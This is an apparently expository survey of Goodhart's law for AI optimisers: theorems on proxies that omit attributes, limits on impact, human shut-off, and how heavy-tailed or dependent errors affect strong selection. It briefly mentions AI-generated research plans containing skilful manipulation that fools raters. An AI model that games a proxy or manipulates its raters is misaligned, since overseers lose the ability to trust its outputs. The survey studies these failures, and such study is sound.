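*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case. A state of the world has several attributes, each with a minimum value. Raising any attribute increases both true utility and the use of a shared resource, and a state is feasible only if it stays within the resource limit. The proxy rises with each attribute it counts, but it leaves out at least one. The only assumptions about the optimiser's route are that it changes the state gradually and brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

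Their first theorem is that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one stayed above that value, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy score, and spending that resource on an attribute the proxy includes would raise the score. The proxy would therefore not yet be at its maximum.

This alone doesn't imply a loss, because the best state may also have the omitted attributes at their floors. To show that true utility can fall without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. For any number c, the states within the resource limit that have true utility of at least c must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that exceeds the resource limit or has true utility below c. Under this condition, optimising the proxy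 eventually pushes true utility below c, however low c is, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof starts with the states that have a utility of at least c. By compactness, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can lower an omitted attribute, if the floor allows it, and use the freed resource to raise a counted one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of at least c, so its utility is below c. Every state that scores at least as high also has a utility below c, and the optimiser eventually reaches such states because it pushes the score towards its maximum.

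Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x. The best state has about 3.32 of each attribute, for a utility of 6.64. If neither attribute can go below 0, maximising the proxy gives an x of about 4.25 and a y of 0. If the lower limit is −100 instead, x rises only to about 4.32 while y falls to −100, so utility is about −96.

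The loss therefore depends on the floor. Neth points out that with floors of 0, an optimiser that starts from 2 of each attribute raises true utility slightly, from 4 to 4.25, but one that starts from 3 of each lowers it.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x + y rises. It ranks all states in the same order, and the optimiser ends in the same place, but no loss can exceed 1. Whether the loss is unlimited therefore depends partly on the scale on which we measure utility. With floors of −100, the loss is about half of the attainable range if utility is x + y, but almost all of it if utility is the bounded function.

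Neth proposes a different condition, which depends only on how the states are ranked. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. By the first theorem, fully optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. The relief agency meets this condition, because it starts with some water and no amount of food is any use without water. Neth finds the condition plausible for attributes that contribute significantly to value. But it assumes most of what the argument needs, since it directly rules out any gain elsewhere that could make up for losing the omitted attribute.

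### When the loss is mild

Changing any one of several assumptions in the relief agency example makes the loss less than total. In each row below, the proxy still counts only food.

| Assumption | Best utility | Proxy's choice (x, y) | True utility there | Share of range lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = xy | 25 | (10, 0) | 0 | 100% |
| u = x + y | 10 | (10, 0) | 10 | 0% |
| u = x + 2y | 20 | (10, 0) | 10 | 50% |
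| u = √x + √y | 4.47 | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 29% |
| u = xy, at least 2 lorries of each | 25 | (8, 2) | 16 | 43% |
| u = xy, each lorry of food needs ¼ lorry of water | 25 | (8, 2) | 16 | 36% |

If utility is additive, the goods can replace each other, as rice and maize might. Leaving one out then loses value only if it adds more utility per lorry than the one the proxy counts.

Diminishing returns make a mix of food and water better than either alone, so the optimiser loses value by choosing only food. If utility is √x + √y, where x is food and y is water, the loss is mild because having no water is not especially bad. If utility is ln x + ln y, which ranks the plans exactly as xy does, the loss grows without limit as y approaches zero.

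If there is no floor, diminishing returns can guarantee an unlimited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their compactness condition holds if three things are true. Utility and resource use must both be sums of separate terms for each attribute. The utility added by an extra unit of resource must never rise as an attribute grows, and must eventually tend to zero. The resources needed for an extra unit of an attribute must never fall below some positive number. Each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less and less, while the omitted attributes reduced to free resources for it lose at least as much value as before.

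Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration is one of the mild cases. A system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot utility during optimisation, and it ends below its starting level for every pair of attributes that the proxy might count. The example doesn't quite meet the conditions for unlimited loss, although they say it does. Pushing an attribute below zero increases the sum of squares, which leaves less room for the attributes the proxy counts, so utility never falls below 14.1.

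If the goods don't share a resource, the first theorem no longer applies. Suppose the agency has 10 lorries that can carry only food and 10 that can carry only water, and is using two of each. Cutting the water supply wouldn't add any food, so an optimiser that only makes changes that raise the proxy score would use all 10 food lorries and leave the water lorries at two. Utility would rise from 4 to 20, but the best plan has a utility of 100, so most of the possible gain would be missed. The water supply also isn't protected, because the proxy gives the same score to every amount of water.

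In the last row of the table, the omitted good is an input to the counted one. The optimiser keeps only the two lorries of water it needs to supply the food, although people would want five.

A proxy that counts every good can still produce the original loss. The proxy x + 0.9y gives water almost the same weight as food, but its maximum is at 10 lorries of food and none of water, where the true utility xy is zero. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for bounded sets of attainable states. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rises with every attribute has its maximum at exactly that state, even if that state has the lowest true utility of all such states. A restaurant's purchasing system that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might therefore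 sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues stress that their theorem shows that such proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

### Omitting one component of a hundred

The forum post *On the fragility of values* gives an example of a proxy that leaves out very little. True utility is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a world is only as good as its worst component. Someone forgets to include autonomy, and the proxy is the minimum of the other 99 components.

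Suppose the 100 components share 1,000 units of some resource and none can be negative. The best allocation gives 10 units to each, for a true utility of 10. The proxy's best allocation gives about 10.1 units to each of the 99 components it counts and nothing to autonomy. Moving from the first allocation to the second raises the proxy score by about 0.1 and lowers true utility from its maximum of 10 to its minimum of 0.

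The descriptions of the two functions differ by only one term in a hundred, but at the chosen allocation their values differ by 10.1, slightly more than the whole range of true utility, so the proxy is not close to the truth everywhere. It would still do very well in a test on random allocations that treat all the components alike, because it would be exactly right except when autonomy was the smallest component, which would happen only one time in 100.

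The post contrasts this with an error in the finished utility function. If the proxy is u + W, where W is always between 0 and 1, optimising it loses at most 1 unit of true utility, because W differs by at most 1 between any two outcomes. That is a tenth of the range in the example, and it would be a thousandth if the resource were 100 times larger. The post concludes that values are fragile while someone is defining them but reasonably robust once a utility function captures them.

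A commenter on the post objected that people may value autonomy mainly as a means to other things, and that an optimiser can produce a lot of something without aiming at it, as the modern economy does with carbon dioxide. The reply was that such by-products are rare, since industry mass-produces only a few of the possible molecules.

Taking the minimum is also an extreme way to combine components. Another commenter noted that it could rule out a plan that multiplies 999 components by a thousand but reduces one by 0.001 per cent. If true utility were instead the sum of the square roots of the hundred components, and the proxy left one out, the optimiser would still give that component nothing, but the loss would be only 0.5 per cent.

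### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes to the set-up prevent the loss if utility and resource use are smooth functions without increasing returns.

The simplest remedy is an optimiser that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. The proxy is then the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. It equals true utility in every state the optimiser can reach, so increasing the proxy also increases true utility. The relief agency would keep its two lorries of water, send eight of food and reach a utility of 16.

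This requires the optimiser to hold constant many attributes that nobody may have listed. Holding them constant can also be undesirable. One referee of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy leaves out. The optimiser would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

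A related remedy is to limit the optimiser's capabilities. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable optimiser will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing only that much will improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough.

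People can also inspect the state at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the optimiser off. Without further assumptions, this does not guarantee any gain. The optimiser might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one before anyone reacts, so the only safe course is to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the counted ones. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from spending one more unit of the resource on it. If the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes, any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility, because the change moves the resource to attributes where each unit adds more utility.

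For example, suppose that utility is √x + √y, where x and y are the numbers of lorries of food and water, and the agency starts with two of food and eight of water, for a utility of 4.24. Food is the more sensitive attribute, so the proxy should count food. Moving three lorries from water to food raises utility to its maximum of 4.47. If nobody checks until seven lorries have moved, utility has fallen to 4, below where it started. The optimiser must therefore work slowly enough for someone to check before it moves too many lorries.

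Improvement can also stop too early. Suppose there are three goods in amounts of 2, 2 and 6, utility is the sum of their square roots, and the proxy can count only one of them. The two scarce goods are equally sensitive, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gain, although moving some of the resource from the plentiful good to either of them would raise utility. Combining the two remedies solves this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the state converges to the best one if the proxy counts the most and the least sensitive attributes, the optimiser holds all the others constant, and people keep updating which attributes the proxy counts.

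The same NeurIPS referee objected that nobody can identify the most sensitive attributes without knowing the true utility function, in which case the optimiser could use that function instead of the proxy. Neth makes a similar objection. The objection is slightly too strong, because small steps require only the sensitivities in the current state, not the whole function. But someone would still have to estimate those sensitivities for every attribute, including those the proxy omits because they are hard to measure.

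Neth considers a less demanding rule, which is to stop when true utility starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse. The relief agency would stop at a utility of 16, when the first lorry of water was about to go. In practice, the harm may appear only after a delay, and a fall in utility may have some other cause. The rule also works only if people can switch the optimiser off.

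## How the tails of the error decide what strong selection yields

The relief agency's proxy failed systematically, because it overrated a plan most when the plan sent no water. Many proxies also contain errors unrelated to true utility, such as luck in a single exam or a referee's mood. Whether a high enough score outweighs such noise depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose, then, that the error is independent of true utility, and that the funder keeps every proposal whose score reaches a threshold t.

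### Three kinds of error

Half of all proposals are worth 1 and the other half are worth 0. The error follows one of three distributions:

- a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, with P(e > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1
- an exponential distribution with mean 1
- a standard normal distribution

The table gives the share of the kept proposals that are worth 1.

| Threshold t | Pareto error | Exponential error | Normal error |
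|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.73 | over 0.9999 |

A worthless proposal needs an error of at least t to pass, while a good one needs only t − 1. The two kinds are equally common, so the odds that a kept proposal is good are P(e ≥ t − 1)/P(e ≥ t). These odds depend on how much rarer errors of at least t are than errors of at least t − 1.

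With Pareto error, these odds are (t/(t−1))³, which is 2.4 at t = 4 but only 1.03 at t = 100. An error of 100 is almost as common as one of 99, so the good proposals' one-unit advantage makes almost no difference. With exponential error, each further unit makes an error 2.72 times rarer, however large it already is, so the odds stay at 2.72. With normal error, each further unit makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the last, and the odds rise from 43 at t = 4 to 291 at t = 6.

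The size of a typical error doesn't explain the differences. The Pareto error has a standard deviation of 0.87 and the other two have a standard deviation of 1, yet the Pareto error gives the worst results at high thresholds. (Its mean is higher, but adding a constant to every score only moves the threshold.)

The same threshold is also stricter under some error distributions than under others. If the funder instead keeps the top thousandth in each case, the share of those kept that are good is 57 per cent with Pareto error, 73 per cent with exponential error and 97 per cent with normal error.

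### When error takes over completely

Kwa and colleagues generalise the Pareto column in their Theorem 5. It assumes that u and e are independent and that three more conditions hold:

- True utility has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. This means that if e₁ and e₂ are two independent draws of the error, P(e₁ + e₂ > x)/P(e > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- For some p > 1, t^p · P(u > t)/P(e > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

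Under these conditions, E[u | û ≥ t] tends to E[u] as t grows, so extreme selection on the proxy gives no more true utility, on average, than picking at random from the base distribution.

Being subexponential is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. The limit is 2 because when the sum of two errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is, and it could be either one. Power laws and log-normal distributions are subexponential, as are distributions whose tails fall like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1. The last condition requires the tail of true utility to be thinner than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t. For example, if the error's tail falls as 1/x³, a utility tail that falls as 1/x^4.5 is thin enough, but one that falls as 1/x^3.5 is not.

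The proof, which also appears in the forum post *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, sorts the options that pass into four regions by their true utility. It uses a distance h(t) that grows without limit as t rises, but so slowly that errors of t − h(t) are hardly more common than errors of t.

1. **u below −h(t).** Such options are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than the rest to pass. They have a negligible effect on the average.
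2. **u between −h(t) and h(t).** Almost all options are here. The error's tail is so flat over this range that selection barely favours the better ones. With the Pareto error, t = 1,000 and h = 10, an option worth 10 is only 6 per cent more likely to pass than one worth −10. The average in this region therefore stays close to the base average.
3. **u between h(t) and t − h(t).** Here an option passes through a combination of fairly high utility and fairly large error. With heavy tails, such combinations are much rarer than a single huge error. For instance, a Pareto error exceeds 100 once in a million draws, but two independent ones both exceed 50 only about once in 16 billion pairs.
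4. **u above t − h(t).** These options pass almost entirely on merit. Each is worth t or so, which could pull up the average, but the last condition makes them too rare to do so.

(For convenience, the proof assumes that true utility has a probability density. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it doesn't need one, and in the table the direct calculation gives the same limit without it.)

The third region differs most from the normal case. A single standard normal draw exceeds 10 about ten billion times less often than two independent draws both exceed 5. When u and e are both normal, a very high score therefore usually comes from large values of both. The companion post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, shows that for tails that fall like e^(−x^c), high scores come from both utility and error if c is above 1, but almost entirely from one or the other if c is below 1.

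### When true utility grows without limit

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues gives a more hopeful result. If u and e are independent, u has a finite mean but no upper bound, and P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) tends to 0 as t grows, then E[u | û > t] goes to infinity.

The condition on the error requires that errors eventually become rarer by an ever larger factor with each additional unit of size. This is slightly stronger than requiring the tail to fall faster than every exponential, because it also rules out tails that fall in widely spaced jumps. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* notes that any fixed distance can be used instead of one unit. The tail of true utility can be much thinner than the error's, provided that true utility has no upper bound.

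The proof uses the same comparison as the table. Take any level c, and compare the options worth less than c with those worth more than c + 1. To pass, an option in the first group needs an error above t − c, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for any option in the second. As t rises, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare relative to errors above t − c − 1, so among the options that pass, the second group eventually outnumbers the first by any factor. The few options worth less than c that still pass cannot lower the overall average much, because their average value is no lower than it was before selection. The overall average therefore ends up above c, however high c is.

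### What "catastrophic" means here

Selection cannot lower the average true utility below its starting value, even in Theorem 5, whose outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise. Among options with a given error, selection keeps those whose true utility is at least t minus that error. This removes the options with the lowest utility, so it can't lower the group's average. Since u and e are independent, the group's average before selection was the same as the average over all options. This holds for every value of the error, so it holds overall.

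With independent errors, selection can at worst lose all the possible gain from choosing. How bad that is depends on the base distribution. A funder whose typical proposal is worth having has only wasted what it spent on assessment. If the typical option is harmful, returning to the average is disastrous, but no worse than choosing blindly.

### The exponential boundary

An exponentially distributed error satisfies neither theorem's condition. It isn't heavy-tailed, but the ratio P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) stays at 0.37 instead of tending to 0. Selection then has a fixed effect, however strong it is.

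Suppose that true utility u is also exponential, with a mean of 0.5, and that the error has a mean of 1. Before selection, the density of u is proportional to e^(−2u). An option with u below the threshold t passes if its error is at least t − u, so it is e^u times as likely to pass as an option with zero utility. Among passing options with u below t, the density is therefore proportional to e^(−2u) · e^u = e^(−u), which has a mean close to 1 when t is large. As t rises, the average true utility of all passing options increases from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.82 at t = 2 and 0.98 at t = 5, and it levels off at 1 even though their scores keep rising without limit.

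If we swap the means, so that utility has the thicker tail, almost all the extra score comes from utility, and its average grows with t. Unlike in Theorem 6, the thickness of the utility tail matters when the error is exponential.

### Normal utility and normal error

When u and e are both normal, and we measure them from their means, there is an exact formula for the average true utility of options with a score of s:

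E[u | û = s] = ρ²s, where ρ² = σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σₑ²).

Here σᵤ and σₑ are the standard deviations of true utility and error, and ρ is the correlation between score and true utility. On average, true utility is the same share of the score however high the score is. That share is 80 per cent if the error's standard deviation is half that of true utility, and 20 per cent if it is double.

Selecting the top fraction by score therefore achieves ρ times the gain from selecting the same fraction by true utility. With a correlation of 0.9, the top 1 per cent by score have an average true utility 2.40 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the truly best 1 per cent. For the top one in a million, the figures are 4.45 and 4.95. The loss is always 10 per cent of the possible gain, but in absolute terms it grows from 0.27 to 0.49 standard deviations and has no upper limit. Stronger selection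 still always increases true utility in this case.

### Uninformative or harmful?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead ask how well the score still correlates with true utility among the options that pass. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation goes to zero and a strong one if it becomes negative. They measure the quality of the proxy by the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true utility, which we can call the noise ratio, ν. When error and true utility are independent, the correlation before selection is ρ = 1/√(1 + ν²).

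For normal utility and error, they prove that the correlation among the top fraction q goes to zero extremely slowly as q shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln(1/q)). A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 overall has a correlation of 0.54 among the top 1 per cent of scorers and 0.36 among the top one in a million. The proxy still works despite this fall, since the average true utility nearly doubles between those two levels, as we have just seen. The correlation falls partly because the remaining options have very similar scores.

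The example with good and worthless proposals shows how the correlation can change sign. The table below gives the average score for each kind of proposal, counting only those that reach a threshold of 4.

| Error | Average score if worth 0 | Average score if worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Exponential | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Pareto | 6.00 | 5.50 |

When an exponential error exceeds a level, it does so by 1 on average, whatever the level. Good and worthless proposals that pass therefore overshoot the threshold by the same average amount, so their scores give no further information about their worth. A Pareto error with this tail exceeds a level by half of that level on average. Worthless proposals need an error of 4 to pass and overshoot by 2 on average, while good ones need an error of 3 and overshoot by 1.5. Among the proposals that pass, a higher score is therefore evidence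 against a proposal. Those just above the threshold are better than average, so raising the threshold removes them first and lowers the average worth of the rest. With normal error, the average overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so a higher score is still evidence in a proposal's favour.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the same things happen when true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, once the threshold reaches 1, the correlation is exactly zero and further selection leaves the average true utility unchanged. With power-law error, the correlation becomes negative, and the average true utility rises at first and then falls back to one half. Even as the noise ratio shrinks to zero, making the proxy almost perfect overall, there is still a level of selection at which the correlation among top scorers is negative, and for some power laws it is close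 to −½. In the limit of extreme selection, the correlation returns to zero from below, because selection no longer distinguishes between good and bad options.

They could not analyse log-normal errors (those whose logarithm is normal) mathematically. Their numerical calculations with a noise ratio of ¼ suggest that average utility rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they warn that the calculations may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold for smaller errors. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues covers this case, so the average must eventually return to one half. The shape of the log-normal distribution also gives reason to doubt the dip. As errors get larger, the rate at which still larger ones become rarer climbs to a single peak and then declines. Average utility can only rise while the threshold is below that peak and can only fall once the threshold is more than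 1 above it, so a dip and a recovery would both have to happen between those two points.

### When true utility is heavy-tailed too

Some kinds of options vary enormously in value. If true utility is heavy-tailed, a very high score might come from an extraordinary option, and the outcome depends on whether the error or true utility has the thicker tail. Suppose the error's tail falls as 1/x³ and that of true utility as 1/x^a.

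| Exponent a | Average true utility as t grows | Correlation among top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | grows in proportion to t | tends to 1 |
| 3.5 | grows, but more slowly than t | positive, tends to 0 |
| 4.5 | returns to the base average | negative, tends to 0 |

In the first row, nearly every option with an extreme score has a correspondingly high true value, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the proxy excellent in such cases. Theorem 5 applies to the last row.

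The middle row is unusual because average true utility rises with the threshold while the share of valuable options falls. If both variables have a minimum of 1, about 9 per cent of the options that score above 100 do so because of their true utility, and these are worth 140 on average. The other 91 per cent are ordinary, so the overall average is about 14, compared with 1.4 before selection. At a threshold of 10,000, only 1 per cent of the options qualify through true utility, but they are worth 14,000 on average, which raises the overall average to about 140. The proxy therefore works very well over many choices, but someone who makes a single choice will almost certainly get an ordinary option.

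(El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative whenever utility has the thinner power-law tail. The constant in their formula is supposed to be positive, but it changes sign when the two exponents differ by less than 1, which makes the correlation positive. The formula for average utility in their own appendix also grows without limit in this case. The switch therefore comes exactly where the third condition of Theorem 5 would put it.)

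Options with extraordinarily high utility also delay the damage from strong selection, when there is any. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case with a noise ratio of 1/256, an error tail of 1/x^2.5 and a utility tail of 1/x⁶, in which average utility begins to fall only when selection keeps about one option in four million. When utility lies between 0 and 1, they find that the damage begins when the fraction kept is similar to the noise ratio.

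### How selective is too selective?

They turn this last finding into a rule of thumb that the fraction kept should be no smaller than the noise ratio, √(1/ρ² − 1). By this rule, a proxy with a correlation ρ of 0.9 can safely be used to select at least the top 49 per cent (the formula gives 48). With a correlation of 0.99 the minimum is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

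These figures are too pessimistic because the paper uses a variance of 1 for a utility spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct value is 1/12. The error's standard deviation is therefore ν/√12, or about 0.29ν, instead of ν. Redoing the calculation for small power-law errors shows that average utility peaks when the fraction kept equals the error's standard deviation. The limits then become about 14 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and 4 per cent for 0.99, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.9994.

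For example, if the correlation is 0.9 and the error's tail falls as 1/x³, average true utility varies with the fraction kept as follows.

| Fraction kept | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| 49% | 0.74 |
| 12% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 |
| One in a million | 0.52 |

The peak here is at 12 per cent rather than 14 because the error is slightly too large for the approximation. Someone who followed the printed rule would stop at 0.74 and miss much of the available gain.

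The same mistake affects the result for exponential error. With a correlation of 0.9, the printed formula implies that average utility levels off at 0.55, barely above that of a random pick, but the corrected figure is 0.86.

Even the corrected rule holds only for a bounded, evenly spread utility with independent power-law errors. If utility and error are both normally distributed, there is no fraction at which to stop selecting, even if the correlation is 0.1. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to work out how strongly one can safely select.

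### Limits and realistic thresholds

The theorems describe the limit as t goes to infinity, which no actual selection reaches. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling and recorded the true utility of the chosen option for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials per setting. True utility had twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal error, true utility rose throughout the range. They also ran six combinations of heavier-tailed error (log-normal or Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails) with normal or Student's t utility. In five of the six, true utility peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, where the error's tail was closest to that of true utility, the peak came only near the end of the range. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never noticeably raised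 true utility.

Choosing the best of 100 options is common, so the decline can begin at practical levels of selection. But someone who stops near the peak gets most of the benefit despite the heavy tail.

Conversely, a light tail gives little protection at moderate thresholds if the errors are large. Suppose the normal error in the example with good and worthless proposals had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. Among the top-scoring 1 per cent of proposals, 57 per cent would be good, compared with 65 per cent under the much smaller Pareto error. The normal error would give better results only under far stronger selection. Among the top one in a million, 62 per cent would be good, compared with 51 per cent under the Pareto error.

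### Making the errors lighter

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies these results to a proposal in which AI systems generate research plans and people rate them. If the plans' true value is light-tailed, the rating errors must be too. If it is heavy-tailed, the errors must not have a much heavier tail than the value. Since nobody knows which case holds, the post recommends aiming for light-tailed errors. It adds that rating errors are unlikely to be independent of true value, because more ambitious plans vary more in value and are harder to rate.

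Rescaling the scores does not help, because any transformation that preserves their order leaves the same options in the top 1 per cent. Capping the scores only creates ties above the cap, which amounts to stopping at a lower threshold.

Combining several independent scores can help, depending on the method. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that an average reduces the typical error but is as heavy-tailed as the worst of its components, and suggest using methods from robust statistics instead. The median is the simplest of these. If three referees each make errors with a tail of 1/x³, averaging their scores makes very large errors about nine times rarer, but the tail still falls as 1/x³. For the median to be far too high, at least two referees must make a large error on the same proposal, so its tail falls as 1/x⁶. In the example with good and worthless proposals, using the median raises the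 good share of the top thousandth from 57 to 82 per cent. The new tail is still heavy, so sufficiently strong selection would bring the share back to one half. The improvement also requires the referees' errors to be independent, since the median doesn't remove a mistake they all make.

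## When the error depends on the true utility

The results on heavy and light tails assume that a proxy's errors are unrelated to true utility. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found this implausible, because proxies usually fail in particular regions. For example, smiling faces are ordinarily good evidence that people are happy, but a world full of smiling dummies would score very highly on a proxy based on smiles, even though those smiles are no evidence of happiness. Similarly, an expert can judge most research plans by reading them, but may misjudge a plan that contains extremely skilful manipulation.

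Kwa and colleagues agree that the error does not seem to be independent of the true utility in practice. They suspect that this dependence explains why optimisation has lowered true utility in some experiments, even though the reward models they examined appear to be light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple case. An algorithm recommends items, each described by a single number, and the user asks for a higher or lower number next time. The algorithm adjusts in steps that shrink over time, and the quantity to optimise is the size of the first step. The user's taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random step sizes, the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with true utility, which is the user's actual satisfaction. But the step size with the highest proxy score (61,099) has a true utility of 986, while the best step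 size has a true utility of 56,539. The error is a deterministic function of the step size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

### Which options pass

Suppose a funder keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold t. Among the options kept, the density of true utility is proportional to

p(u) · P(e ≥ t − u | u),

where p(u) is the density before selection and the second factor is the chance that an option with utility u passes.

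If the error is independent of the true utility u, an option's chance of passing never falls as u rises, because a better option needs a smaller error to pass, so selection can't lower average true utility. If the error depends on u, a worse option may have a better chance of passing, even though it needs a larger error.

### Errors only on ordinary options

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to one natural way of weakening the independence assumption. True utility is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. So at every level of utility the error is light-tailed and averages zero, and the proxy equals true utility for the best options.

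The table compares this proxy with one that has the same normal error on every option.

| Threshold t | Average true utility, error only where u is between −1 and 1 | Average true utility, same error everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

At a threshold of 1, the accurately scored options with utility above 1 make up 42 per cent of those that pass. At a threshold of 4, they make up less than 1 per cent. To pass at 4, an accurately scored option needs a true utility four standard deviations above the mean, while an ordinary option needs an error of only about two standard deviations. Nearly all the options that pass are therefore ordinary ones with lucky errors. When every option has errors, good options can also have lucky ones, and smaller errors are enough for them to pass. Removing the errors from the best options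 therefore makes strong selection work much worse.

Direct calculation gives a limit of 1 for average true utility in Kwa and colleagues' example, not 0 as they state. Among the ordinary options, one with a utility of 1 needs an error of at least t − 1 to pass the threshold t, while one with a utility of 0 needs an error of at least t. At t = 20, an error of at least 19 is about 140 times as likely as one of at least 20, and this ratio grows without limit as t rises. The utility of the selected options therefore concentrates at the top of the noisy range. Kwa and colleagues' point still holds, because the gain from selection is bounded in either case, whereas it would be unlimited with independent light-tailed errors. The average also approaches 1 extremely slowly. It is 0.74 at a threshold of 1, and even lower at a threshold of 10, which only about one option in two million passes.

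If the errors instead affect only options with a utility between −2 and −1, the same argument gives a limit of −1, so selection does worse than a random pick, which averages 0.

### Normal utility and normal error

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which utility and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of u, b the variance of e, and c their covariance, with both means zero. For large m, they show that

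E[u | û > m] ≈ m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

For options that score exactly m, the right-hand side equals the average. If c is zero, it reduces to the earlier formula for independent variables.

They state the result for a > b, when utility varies more than the error. A covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size, so a + c is positive and average true utility grows without limit. They conclude that for light tails "dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect".

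If the error is negatively correlated with the true utility, selecting for higher scores can make the outcome worse, even when both distributions have light tails. Suppose the utility u and the error e are jointly normal with mean zero, and the score is u + e. If u has variance 1, e has variance 9 and their covariance is −2, then the covariance of u with the score is −1 and the variance of the score is 6. An option with a score of m therefore has an expected utility of −m/6, which falls without limit as m rises. This happens because each extra unit of utility lowers the expected error by 2, and so lowers the expected score by 1.

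Such a proxy would be easy to detect, because its correlation with true utility is −0.41 before any selection. In the jointly normal case, the sign of a + c determines both the sign of this correlation and whether selection helps or harms, so a proxy that is positively correlated with true utility on a random sample remains useful at every level of selection. This guarantee depends on joint normality. In the example from Kwa and colleagues with the noisy range moved to between −2 and −1, the variables are not jointly normal, and strong selection does harm even though the overall correlation is positive.

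Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that a negative covariance raises the expected utility of high scorers and a positive one lowers it. This is true at a given score when a > b. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25, an option with a score of m has an expected utility of 0.94m when c is −0.2, compared with 0.73m when c is 0.2. But a positive covariance also spreads the scores out, so the same score is less exceptional. In this example, a funder who keeps a fixed share of the options does better with the positive covariance. Keeping the top 1 per cent gives an average utility of 2.49, compared with 2.31 with the negative covariance.

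### Worse options with larger errors

In a second example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true utility has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. The error is always at least η, and for x ≥ η,

P(e > x | u) = exp(−u[(x/η)^k − 1]).

(In the paper's notation, k is b − 1.) The smaller u is, the more slowly this probability falls as x grows. Averaged over all options, the error has a power-law tail, with P(e > x) = (η/x)^k. But if k is above 1, the error's tail at any given positive utility falls faster than every exponential, so the overall tail is heavy only because options with utility close to zero can have very large errors.

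As the threshold m grows, the average true utility of the options that pass approaches

E[u | û > m] ≈ (η/m)^k.

The average therefore tends to 0, the worst possible value. If the errors had been independent but just as heavy-tailed, it would have returned to 1, the same as for a random pick.

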